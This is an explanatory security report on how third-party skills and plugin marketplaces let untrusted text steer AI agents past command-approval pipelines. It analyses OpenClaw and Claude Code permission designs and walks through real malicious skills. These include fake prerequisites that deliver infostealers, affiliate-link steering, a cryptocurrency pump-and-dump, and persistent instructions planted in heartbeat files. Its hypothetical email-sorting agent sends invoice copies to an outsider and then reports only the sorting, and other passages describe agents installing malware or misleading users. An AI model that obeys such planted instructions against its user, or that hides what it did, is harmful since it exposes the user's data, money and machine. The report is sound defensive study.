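# Skill and plugin marketplaces as a way around an AI agent's command controls

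## Agents, skills and the marketplaces that distribute them

A skill is a folder of instructions, mostly ordinary prose but sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to learn a task such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code. Anyone can write one, and public marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of them. The agent acts on the instructions with whatever access its user has granted, which may include files, a command line, an email account or stored passwords. A stranger's text file can therefore direct a program that has its user's permissions. Many agent products check each command before running it, but by then the text has already influenced which command the agent requests.

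### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model cannot open a file or send a message on its own. Before each output, the software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives as input. That text includes standing instructions from the operator (the person or organisation that sets up the agent and whose instructions it should follow), the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier actions. The output may be an ordinary reply or contain a tool call, which is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. One request from a user can set off dozens of these rounds.

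A programmer might ask a coding agent what has changed in a project since the last saved version. The model outputs a tool call for "git diff HEAD", a standard command that lists these changes. The agent's software runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the list to the model's context window. The model then summarizes the changes.

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) contrast agents with conventional software, where the code determines behaviour and an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a bug in it. In an agent, they write, the model's output is "itself a control signal", so an attacker can attack through any text that reaches the context window. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Unless the user confines it to a sandbox (an isolated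 environment), its commands run with full access to the machine's files and processes.

### A skill from publication to use

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The body below it contains the instructions, which can be in any format. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional.

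Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a harmless example named summarize-changes. The skill's description tells the agent to use it when someone asks what changed or wants a review of their edits. Its body contains instructions to summarize the edits in two or three bullet points, then list risks such as missing error handling. It has no separate script.

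A skill's author can share it by uploading its folder to a marketplace or leaving it in a public code repository where a marketplace can find it. A user who finds the listing types a single command, and the installer copies the folder into a directory where the agent looks for skills. At this point, the installation has only added text to the user's disk.

When the next session starts, the agent's software scans that directory and loads a catalogue of skill names and descriptions into the context window, leaving the bodies of the skills on disk. Each catalogue entry takes 50 to 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the Agent Skills guide for developers of agents, so a user can keep dozens of skills installed.

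Now the user asks, "What did I change?" Most products rely on the model, rather than a keyword rule, to match this question to the skill, and the model has only the catalogue to go on. Willison (2025) reproduced the prompt that OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding agent, used for this step, which included an instruction to treat the description as the "primary trigger signal". Whoever writes the description therefore has a good deal of influence over when the model uses the skill, and the model will often use a skill whose description claims wide relevance.

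After the model picks the skill, it issues a tool call to read SKILL.md, and the software returns the whole text. Some products provide a special tool for this instead of the ordinary file reader. A user can also skip the selection step by typing the skill's name as a command, and the software then inserts the text itself. Either way, the instructions are now in the context window, and the model follows them by writing the bullet points and then the risks.

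Claude Code adds a feature that lets a skill's author mark a line in SKILL.md as a command. Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with its output before the model sees the file, without a tool call by the model. The example skill, summarize-changes, uses this to include the current edits in the text the model reads. A setting disables the feature. Claude Code also doesn't run these commands when it has downloaded the skill from the user's online account into an ordinary session on the user's own machine.

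Anthropic notes that a loaded skill's text stays in context across later turns, so it is still there after the task ends. The Agent Skills guide recommends protecting that text when the software trims or summarises a long conversation, because an agent that loses its instructions midway gets worse without any visible error. The guide also recommends letting the agent read a skill's supporting files without asking the user each time. Both recommendations are sensible for a useful skill, but they also keep a harmful skill in context longer and give people fewer chances to inspect it.

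Products differ in when the agent receives each piece of text. According to OpenClaw's current *Skills* documentation, OpenClaw takes a snapshot of the eligible skills at the start of a session and reads a full SKILL.md only on demand. According to an earlier version of *Skills*, the list the agent receives contains each skill's name, description and file location. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the SKILL.md files themselves enter the context window at session start, but according to the current documentation only the list does. When there are too many skills to list in full, OpenClaw gives the agent a search tool that also covers some of the instruction text. It tells the agent to look for a relevant skill before any work that involves files or specialised tools.

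Claude Code also loads a skill's body only when the agent uses the skill, unless a developer has preloaded it into a subagent, a helper agent with its own context window. The subagent then has the full text from the start. Both products pick up edits to ordinary skill files during a session, so the text a user read before installing a skill may differ from what the agent reads later.

### Plugins, tool servers and marketplaces

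A plugin is an installable package that may bundle skills with code, tool connections and settings. OpenClaw's browser plugin, for example, includes a skill for carrying out multi-step browser tasks. The skill loads whenever the plugin is on, so a user who wants only browser control also gets the skill's instructions. In Claude Code, a plugin can also include hooks, which are commands that the software runs automatically at fixed points in a session.

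Tool servers are separate from skills and plugins, though plugins often include connections to them. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) describes as a standard for connecting AI models to tools, data and applications. A tool server lets the agent request actions, such as searching a customer database, and carries them out in its own program, which someone else may administer. A skill tells the agent what to do with the tools it already has. The two can overlap, since a tool server's descriptions of its tools also enter the context window and a skill may contain scripts.

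Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that skills run locally with the user's privileges, while the code behind an MCP tool runs on a separately administered server. That holds for coding agents on a personal computer, the case they studied. On Anthropic's hosted platform, according to its developer documentation, skills live inside a virtual machine with its own file system, so the same skill can reach much less of the user's property there.

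In this report, a marketplace is any public registry or index from which people find and install skills or plugins. Some marketplaces host the packages. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, accepts uploads from publishers, and files on the user's machine record which version of each skill came from it. Others only index what is already on GitHub. The two registries in Liu and colleagues' study, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, crawled public repositories and collected the descriptions. In January 2026 they listed a combined 98,380 skills from 11,246 repositories, and neither had any central vetting. The operator of a hosting marketplace can withdraw a package from its servers, whereas the operator of an index can only remove the listing. The files stay in the author's repository, where the author can still edit them and other people can still install them.

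Some collections are not open to everyone. When Anthropic published the skill format as a standard, it also launched a directory of skills built by partners such as Atlassian, Figma and Stripe, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*. Companies also run private collections. Jones's *Agent Skills* describes an internal marketplace of several hundred skills at the payments company Block, and a scheme at the marketing agency Brainlabs in which staff from any department submit skills and a person reviews each one before it reaches colleagues' agents.

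Some agents can install skills from outside their own marketplace. Hermes, an agent from a different maker, can install skills from ClawHub, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, and OpenClaw can install them from other registries or directly from a repository. Some skills need no installation. Many coding agents look for skills inside the project they are working on, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's project may get the stranger's skills with it. The Agent Skills guide advises developers to load these skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, to keep repositories from "silently injecting instructions" into the context window.

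### Prompt injection, and why skills are a special case

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, an agent summarising a web page might find a sentence telling AI systems to forward the user's recent emails, though the user asked only for a summary. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's rules and the page's contents as one body of text and may fail to tell them apart.

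An agent reading a web page should treat it as material to summarise and follow no instructions in it. This rule is easy to state, and developers can train models to follow it and write it into the operator's instructions, though models sometimes break it.

The rule does not work for skills, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow the instructions in SKILL.md rather than treat them as mere material. Suwansathit and colleagues say OpenClaw's skills have "operator-level trust", meaning that the agent treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions, even if a stranger wrote it. The agent would have to judge whether each instruction belongs to the job the user had in mind, which is often unclear from the text. For example, summarize-changes could have one more line asking the agent to send the list of edits to an outside review service. In a company that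 pays for such a service, that line could be the reason for having the skill, but anywhere else the same line would hand over private code.

OpenClaw tells users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and to read them before enabling them. This is sound advice, but a reader who takes "code" literally may check the scripts and skim the prose. Liu and colleagues, who later confirmed malicious skills in both registries they examined, argue that skills combine the privileges of installed software with free text's exposure to prompt injection. Browser extensions and software packages have long had the first problem, but a conventional package does not usually include prose instructions that the computer will follow.

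### A short history

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The idea came out of work on Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), Claude Code handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Within weeks developers had put thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for competing agents. By mid-December Willison had found that OpenAI had added skills to ChatGPT and Codex CLI with little announcement. He had expected the format to be easy for other platforms to copy, since any model that can read files can use a folder with a text file in it. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025.

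OpenClaw developed alongside it. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the project was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks of going viral, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest. Its growth brought a large new audience to ClawHub, including many users who were connecting an agent to their private messages and computers. The first large indexes of skills for coding agents were also filling up that winter.

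On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had co-founded. The standard was one of four additions that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced. The foundation had started in December 2025 with MCP, Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md as its first projects, and some accounts mistakenly give that date for the handover. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals, and the roadmap Anthropic proposed for them includes security guidance for people who write and install skills.

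By then more than 70 agent platforms supported the format. Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones attributes the same figures to a single registry, skills.sh, over seven months. Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard* credits that registry to Andrew Qu of the web-hosting company Vercel. Because skills.sh is one of several registries, the totals probably leave out many skills shared elsewhere. They also don't measure the number of users, since one person can install many skills and install the same one more than once.

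## What a command-policy pipeline checks and what it cannot see

A command-policy pipeline is the set of checks that determine whether an agent's command may run. Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw's pipeline into three phases: a lexical check, which compares the command's text against an allowlist of permitted commands; a lookup of approvals; and execution.

### One command through OpenClaw's pipeline

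Suppose a developer runs OpenClaw on a work laptop and lets it use "git push", which uploads saved changes to the team's shared repository. The developer finishes a fix and asks the agent to publish it. The model outputs a tool call for "git push", and OpenClaw forwards it to the process on the laptop that runs commands.

In the first phase, that process splits the text into a program, git, and its arguments, here only "push". It then looks for a matching entry on the agent's allowlist. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an entry can give a program's bare name or its location on disk, and can add a pattern that the arguments must match. An entry for git alone would also permit commands that delete branches or discard edits, so our developer's entry allows only the argument "push". If the model had chained several commands on one line, each would have needed a matching entry.

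The second phase settles what happens next, which depends on the operator's chosen mode. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five:

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Command not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Refused | Refused |
| allowlist | Runs | Refused without a prompt |
| ask | Runs | A person decides |
| auto | Runs | A reviewing model allows it once, refuses it or passes it to a person |
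| full | Runs | Runs |

The developer's "git push" matches, so it runs in every mode except deny. Without a match, ask mode would have shown the developer the command and offered to allow it once, allow it always or refuse it. "Always" covers only the same arguments in the same directory. If nobody is available to answer, OpenClaw refuses by default.

The third phase runs the command. OpenClaw keeps a record of the approved command and working directory and ignores later edits to them. Before running the command, it checks that the program on disk is still the same one, and it refuses to run a script that has changed since approval. The command then runs with whatever file access the machine or sandbox gives it.

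These checks focus on making sure that the command that runs is the one the allowlist or the person approved. OpenClaw promises little more, describing approvals as a way to "reduce accidental execution risk". On an ordinary machine the default mode is `full`, so there is no allowlist check or routine prompt until the operator picks a stricter mode. Inside a sandbox the default is `deny`. The pipeline also covers only commands. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the agent reads files and fetches web pages within its own process, so those actions don't pass through the pipeline's three phases. OpenClaw has separate rules for which tools an agent has.

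### Claude Code's rules and pre-approved tools

Claude Code's permission rules cover file edits, web requests and MCP tools as well as commands. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands but runs a built-in set of read-only ones without asking. An allow rule for "git push" would let our developer's request through, as the allowlist did in OpenClaw.

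Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so instructions affect what the model attempts but "don't change what Claude Code allows". A skill therefore can't get past a deny rule by telling the model that the rule no longer applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a command rule matches text, so it can miss the same program when the command is written differently, and that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

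However, a skill can bring its own permissions. The header of SKILL.md may include allowed-tools, a field in the open Agent Skills standard that lists tools the agent can use without asking. In Claude Code, a skill for saving work might list "git add" and "git commit", and the user would then not be prompted for them. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the skill to those tools. All other tools stay available under the normal rules.

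Anthropic's documentation says the permission ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's text lasts longer. The documentation includes an example of a skill that draws charts. Its body tells the agent to run a script from the skill's own folder, and its header approves exactly that command, so the script runs without a prompt. This is convenient when the skill's author is honest, but it also means that one person, possibly a stranger, has written both the request and the permission for it.

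Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" and tells users to review a project's skills before trusting the project. Grants from those skills take effect only after the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder, and the user's own deny rules still block whatever they match. An organisation can also have Claude Code apply only the permission rules that its administrators set. Anthropic says a skill's grant then has no effect.

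OpenClaw's nearest equivalent is an optional setting that treats any program mentioned by a known skill as allowlisted. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called this an "implicit convenience allowlist" and advised operators who want strict control to leave it off. In OpenClaw the operator decides once for all skills, whereas in Claude Code each skill comes with its own list.

### The same command from two sources

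A week after publishing the fix, the developer asks the agent what has changed in the project. The agent loads a marketplace skill for summarising changes, and the skill's last instruction is to publish those changes. Some of the saved work isn't ready for colleagues to see. The model writes the summary and then outputs a tool call for "git push".

Because the program, argument, directory and allowlist are the same as before, the pipeline gives the same verdict, and the unfinished work goes out.

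The pipeline's verdict depends only on the request (the program, its arguments, the directory, the environment and the agent's identity) and the policy, including stored approvals. Neither includes the text that caused the request, so identical requests get the same verdict under the same policy, whoever wrote the instruction behind them. The operator can change the policy to ban "git push", but this also stops the agent from publishing the developer's finished work. No policy can permit that push and refuse an identical one that the developer did not want.

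Suwansathit and colleagues write that the policy engine "sees a legitimate tool call". They divide attacks on agents into six stages, five of which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. They add context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it will ask for what the attacker wants. This stage requires no code to run and comes before execution, so the command check starts after the attacker has steered the model.

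The pipeline records in part where a request came from. Each OpenClaw request identifies its agent and session, and each agent has a separate allowlist. This doesn't help within a single session, because a tool call doesn't record which sentence led to it, and often several did. Origin labels, which mark who wrote each piece of text in the context window, are an attempt to supply some of the missing information.

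Unlike the pipeline, a developer who answers an approval prompt knows that the request was for a summary, and might wonder why the agent is trying to publish something. But in ask mode, a command on the allowlist doesn't trigger a prompt. When a prompt does appear, OpenClaw's Mac app shows the command, the directory, the agent and the machine, and the developer would have to work out what role the skill played.

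Both products can also hand the decision to a second model. OpenClaw's auto mode sends commands that aren't on the allowlist to a reviewer. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* lists what this reviewer receives: the command, its arguments, the directory, the names of environment variables, the machine and an analysis of the command's structure. The reviewer can use these to judge whether a command looks dangerous, but the list doesn't include the user's request. Codex can send actions that would otherwise need a person's approval to a reviewer instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

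Claude Code's reviewer receives more context. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the auto mode classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's earlier tool calls, and blocks actions that go beyond the request. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in auto mode, while Enterprise plans start in Manual. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it directly.

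This is an exception to the limit above, because the verdict now depends on what the user asked for. The classifier still doesn't trace where an instruction came from. It compares the action with the request, so a harmful step that resembles the task may get through. If the developer has an allow rule for "git push", that rule approves the second push and the classifier never runs. Without one, Anthropic's defaults still let the agent push to the repository it is working in, unless the push breaks another rule, for example by exposing secrets. The classifier would block the push if the developer had said "don't push" earlier in the conversation, but few people think to forbid a push they have no reason to expect.

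### Failures below, beside and above the model's reasoning

Suwansathit and colleagues sort the ways around OpenClaw's policy into three classes, according to where each stands in relation to the model's reasoning.

Failures below the agent's reasoning occur in the command check itself. The check interprets a command differently from the computer, so something runs that the policy should have stopped. Programmers can fix these failures in the checking code, but OpenClaw's check needed several separate repairs for what the paper regards as one underlying mistake, assuming that a command's text reveals what it will do.

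Failures outside the pipeline's reasoning occur because the agent trusts a skill before any policy applies. When the paper appeared in April 2026, OpenClaw copied skills from the marketplace into its working directory without checking a signature or a hash, then trusted their text as much as the operator's. A better command check wouldn't have changed this, because the check played no part in deciding what to trust.

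Ordinary prompt injection enters before the agent's reasoning. The advisories in this class involve information that OpenClaw put into the context window as plain data, including Slack channel details, error log headers and folder names. Its programmers had not considered that someone might write a folder name as an instruction.

A malicious skill belongs to the second class because of how it gets in, but it works like the third, in that the model reads harmful text and acts on it. The usual defence against the third class is to tell the agent to ignore orders in outside text, but this doesn't work for skills.

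A rule that denies a command blocks it even when injected text is influencing the model. The paper therefore overstates one point about the third class when it says that such a model may use a tool "that policy would otherwise have denied", making the policy irrelevant. Injected text can get the model to attempt actions it would otherwise refuse, and it can exploit everything the policy permits, which is a lot on a default OpenClaw installation.

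In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by following an agent through five stages, from initialization to execution. Skills load in the first stage and command controls act in the last. Deng and colleagues argue that defences at single points miss attacks that unfold across several stages. They also observe that attackers often split a harmful job into steps that look harmless individually, which is a further difficulty for any check that evaluates each command separately.

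### What the 470 advisories count

The three classes come from Suwansathit and colleagues' study of 470 security advisories, or notices of software flaws, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. By the study's count, 77 concern the command-policy engine, 28 concern the distribution of plugins and skills, and 11 concern the context window. Just over half, 240, concern either the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components or the adapters for messaging apps.

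The paper's discussion of skills cites 7 advisories, a count from an earlier snapshot in February that had 190 in total. Between the two snapshots, plugins and skills rose from 3.7% to 6.0% of advisories, while the command-policy engine fell from 24.2% to 16.4%.

Advisories report defects in OpenClaw's own code, so their counts don't establish that the command check is nearly three times as dangerous as the skill marketplace. The paper describes two of the seven early advisories on plugins and skills, and both report such defects, one in how OpenClaw unpacked plugins during installation and one in how it loaded their hooks. A malicious skill that uses OpenClaw as designed isn't a defect in the code and needn't produce an advisory, so the count of 28 might not rise even if ClawHub filled up with such skills. The paper's own example, a fake finance skill called yahoofinance, came to light through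 an ordinary issue report on GitHub.

The advisory counts also reflect where people looked. The first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit, and the later waves grew as more researchers joined and the project got better at handling reports. A single wrong assumption can also lead to many advisories. Thirteen of those on messaging apps come from the same error about how to identify a sender.

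Severity ratings are also a poor guide to risk. One entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's allowlist on Macs. OSV's *OpenClaw* rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 (High) under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 5.1 (Medium) under version 4. It affects only people who had turned on the optional allowlist and written its entries in a certain way, so the default installation is unaffected. More generally, advisories about allowlist bypasses don't apply to machines in full mode, which are less safe because they have no allowlist.

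The corpus better supports a narrower conclusion, that operators shouldn't rely on OpenClaw's command check alone, even for the commands it examines. The check exists to stop bad commands, yet it had dozens of reported flaws within eleven weeks.

### What the pipeline still stops

Suwansathit and colleagues write in their conclusion that the yahoofinance skill evaded "the entire exec policy pipeline". It did so by having the agent pass installation instructions to the user, who would then run the command outside OpenClaw. Not every malicious skill evades the pipeline this way. When a skill makes the agent run a command, the request goes through the same three phases as any other, and the pipeline may well block it.

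On the developer's laptop, the mode is set to ask and the allowlist contains only "git push" and a text-search program. If a skill tells the agent to download and start an unknown program, the request matches neither entry, so the developer gets a prompt. In allowlist mode, OpenClaw would block the request without a prompt. The skill's author can still use "git push" to publish the developer's work too early, but can't easily install anything, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants control of the machine.

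A shorter allowlist gives more protection, but agents that write software tend to need long ones. They have to run interpreters, which execute code in languages such as Python, and package managers, which download other people's code. A rule that permits an interpreter with any arguments lets the agent do almost anything the user could do. Evidently for this reason, Claude Code suspends such rules whenever a session enters auto mode and keeps only narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. OpenClaw has an optional setting that requires approval for code typed directly into a command, even when the interpreter is on the allowlist. A sandbox can limit the damage from harmful commands that these controls let through.

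OpenClaw describes asking a person about every unlisted command as "noisy for busy agents", which was one of its reasons for adding a reviewing model. Someone who has approved thirty sensible requests in a morning may also not study the next one closely, particularly when the skill has given the agent a plausible reason for it.

The pipeline can only refuse commands that the agent issues. A skill can also change what the agent writes in its answer or persuade the user to do something by hand. In both cases the agent issues no command, so the pipeline has nothing to refuse.

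## How a skill does harm through instructions alone

An instruction-only attack uses the text of a skill to make an agent do harm, so the attacker needs no bundled code or software bug. The instructions can be in the body of SKILL.md or, as *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) points out, in the name and description in its header. The best-known case is yahoofinance, the fake finance skill on ClawHub.

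### The yahoofinance skill, step by step

The skill's publisher listed it as a tool for looking up stock data. SKILL.md began with instructions for installing a separate utility that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users had to download and run a program. Mac users had to paste a command from a web page into Terminal, the Mac's command line. The file ended with a warning that stock lookups wouldn't work without the utility.

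The prerequisite was false. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the skill had no finance functions and existed only to show the user these instructions. Many legitimate skills depend on other programs, so a list of prerequisites isn't suspicious in itself.

Suppose a user who has installed the skill asks for a share price. The model receives SKILL.md with the same authority as the operator's instructions, and according to the file, the lookup won't work until the user installs the utility. If the model accepts this, it will pass the installation instructions on to the user. The user then reads them in a chat with their own agent rather than on a stranger's website, and that agent may have given them good advice all week.

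If the user starts the installer, it runs like any other program they open, with their permissions and outside OpenClaw's controls.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists the yahoofinance skill as part of a campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency keys. The campaign needed "no technical exploits". The publisher's account has since disappeared from ClawHub. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Suwansathit and colleagues identify a victim, so the final steps are what the publisher intended to happen, and it is unclear how many users took them.

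Another publisher's "Yahoo Finance" skill used the same trick. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that analysts scanned the skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. No engine flagged it, as it contained almost no code. The analysts then followed its Mac instructions to the end and found Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, which 16 engines recognised as malware. VirusTotal summed up the case as "The malware is the workflow," because the skill did harm through its instructions, which the scan did not detect.

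### Did the attack stay inside the context window?

In the attack described by Suwansathit and colleagues, the persuasion began in the LLM context, when the model read a false prerequisite and repeated it. The malware ran on the user's computer because a person started it, as the paper's list of steps makes clear. The abstract's claim that the skill executed a dropper (a program that fetches and installs malware) "entirely within the LLM context" can't be right as it stands, because a context window holds text and programs don't run in it. The attack avoided OpenClaw's command check, but it still depended on running a program.

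The paper concludes that protection against such skills must come before their text reaches the agent, through review, signing and labels on third-party text. These would help, but an attack that ends with someone launching a program also has to get past the computer's protections, which may include antivirus software, operating system checks and an employer's rules about what staff can install.

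The security company Trend Micro examined the Mac malware from 39 similar skills and found several such obstacles. The Mac's security assessment rejected the file, and 26 antivirus engines detected it. To steal all the data it targeted, the malware needed the user to dismiss the warnings, type a password into a fake dialogue box and let it control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users may already have granted permission to control Finder for other reasons.

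Trend Micro also found that the trick can work without a person running the installer. OpenClaw could visit the page, read the installation instructions and run the command itself. With GPT-4o as its model, it either installed the fake utility silently or kept prompting the user to install it. With Claude Opus 4.5, it detected the trick and stopped. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows that the same SKILL.md can lead to quite different outcomes depending on the model.

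When the agent runs the installer, the request goes through the command check, so the outcome depends on the mode the operator has chosen. An attacker therefore gains the most from having the user run the installer by hand when the operator has turned on a stricter mode.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes evilweather, a weather skill whose documentation includes a command that displays the weather in London and then adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. This is also an instruction-only attack, since the skill needs no script, but the command check applies to the whole command. An allowlist entry for the weather lookup wouldn't cover the part that adds the key, because OpenClaw requires a match for each command in a chain. VirusTotal considers the skill a proof of concept. The key is useful only on a machine that accepts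 remote logins.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) says instruction-level attacks differ from conventional malware because "the operating system never executes the payload"; the agent carries it out by following instructions. This describes only the first half of the yahoofinance attack, but it fits many of the attacks below, which need no malware.

### Misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use

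Suppose a skill for sorting email has sensible instructions except for one, which tells the agent to send a copy of every message containing an invoice to an outside address for archiving. The agent already has a tool for sending email because its user wants it to answer routine messages. It sorts the inbox, sends the copies and reports that the inbox is sorted.

OpenClaw's command check doesn't apply here, because sending a message through a mail tool isn't a command. Claude Code's permission rules do cover such tools, but a user who has allowed the agent to send mail won't get a prompt for each message. In auto mode, its classifier might block the copies, since the user asked only for a tidy inbox. Otherwise, the main evidence is in the sent-mail folder, which the user might not check.

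*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) describes the closest documented example, a laboratory experiment in which GPT-5 wrote harmful instructions to insert into harmless skills from ClawHub. In one case, the instructions added to an email skill direct the agent to treat messages from a particular sender as commands that take priority. An agent that obeyed would let that sender control it by ordinary email. Saha and colleagues used these skills to test a marketplace's review process, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would obey.

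There are observed cases of this kind in finance. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace's screening had not blocked. Three of them delivered conventional malware:

- Two posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for financial charts. Both had a false prerequisite like yahoofinance's, and it led to a program that steals data from Macs.
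- The third, omnicogg, presented itself as a way to connect an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify. Its README file contained a command that installed Atomic Stealer, followed by enough filler to make the file too large for many scanners.

The other two, money-radar and letssendit, made money from what the agent did with its ordinary abilities.

The money-radar skill offered advice on brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to begin each use by downloading a list of about 60 products from a website. Every product came with an affiliate link, which earns a commission for whoever supplied it, and SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without changing the installed skill.

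Affiliate fraud usually alters a link that someone was already going to click, but Unit 42 points out that money-radar also produced the recommendation. Many honest comparison websites earn commissions too. The harm here is that a user who asked for a comparison got a sales list presented as expert advice. Unit 42 does not estimate how many people followed the links or how much it cost them.

The agent does issue a command in this case, to download the product list, and a strict allowlist could block it. But the pipeline treats it as an ordinary request for data. The harm comes later, when the agent writes its answer and the user acts on it, and neither step involves a command.

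The letssendit skill instructed agents that could spend cryptocurrency to pay into the skill operator's digital wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to them. The token would then go on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine interest. The operator could sell as the price rose and leave those buyers with the losses, a fraud known as pump and dump.

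In this scheme, the agents' owners provide the money and the apparent demand, but many of the victims are strangers who never installed anything. A control that checks whether an agent may make payments would allow these, because the owner had given the agent that ability. The payments leave a public record on the blockchain. Unit 42 describes parts of the scheme as things the operator would or could do, and gives no total for the losses.

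Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

### Instructions that outlive the skill

Deleting a skill removes its folder, but by then the agent may have copied some of the skill's text elsewhere. OpenClaw keeps several files of standing instructions in the agent's working directory. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, AGENTS.md contains rules for its behaviour, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks that the agent carries out at regular intervals without a message from the user. A line copied from a skill into any of these files can influence the agent long after it has stopped using the skill.

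VirusTotal found two skills on ClawHub that use such files. One, wake-up, presents itself as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. It installs a HEARTBEAT.md file and has the agent process it every four hours, so the agent stays in contact with the publisher's server for new instructions. SKILL.md also directs the agent to recruit other agents, and the server records who recruited whom. VirusTotal thinks the skill may be an art project or a social experiment.

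The other, devinism, is presented as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Users who follow its documentation run an installer from the internet, which adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. OpenClaw loads these reminders into the context window every time the agent runs, and they may remain after the user deletes the skill. VirusTotal warns that someone could use the same method to tell an agent to run commands without asking. Such an instruction can't switch off OpenClaw's own approval prompts, but it could stop a cautious model from checking with the user when OpenClaw doesn't require approval.

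Because devinism uses an installer, it doesn't work through instructions alone. However, an agent with permission to edit files could make the same changes itself, and those edits wouldn't go through OpenClaw's command check. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude Code skill that relies on a script to add a hook to the agent's settings. Every later session then downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again.

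Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* demonstrates a slower approach, using a skill that is harmless when the user installs it. OpenClaw labels text from web pages, emails and similar sources as untrusted, and uses the label to instruct the agent not to follow instructions in that text. Files in the workspace don't get this label. Terra Security's researchers tested whether an outsider could get new instructions into the workspace after the user had installed the skill.

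In the demonstration, the user installs a simple monitoring skill from GitHub, which avoids ClawHub's review. Following the setup instructions, the user adds one line to HEARTBEAT.md so that the agent will run the skill's maintenance routine at each heartbeat. The routine includes applying any updates the publisher describes in another of the skill's files. Later, the publisher adds to that file an instruction to send OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address. At the next heartbeat, the agent reads the instruction as part of a trusted routine and sends the configuration file.

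Terra Security reported this to OpenClaw, which didn't accept it as a vulnerability. In OpenClaw's view, HEARTBEAT.md and other workspace files are trusted by design, and a user who points HEARTBEAT.md at someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. Terra Security replied that the user approved the routine as it was at installation, but the attacker wrote the harmful part later. OpenClaw agreed that scanners designed for code have more trouble detecting malicious prose.

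OpenClaw is right that its software worked as designed and that a person gave the permission. But to understand that permission, the user would have had to realise that one line about a status check let the publisher give the agent new orders indefinitely. The setup instructions don't make this obvious, and many careful readers would miss it. It is probably fairest to say that the user agreed to trust the publisher after a poor explanation of what that allowed. OpenClaw could make this safer without conceding that it is a bug.

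The command check might still stop part of the attack. Terra Security notes that any script the agent starts this way is still subject to OpenClaw's command policy. Fetching the update and sending the file may also require commands, depending on the agent's other tools. Heartbeats often happen when nobody is at the keyboard, and in ask mode OpenClaw refuses an unlisted command if nobody answers. The command check would not stop an update that only changed what the agent writes to its user.

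### Bad code and bad advice

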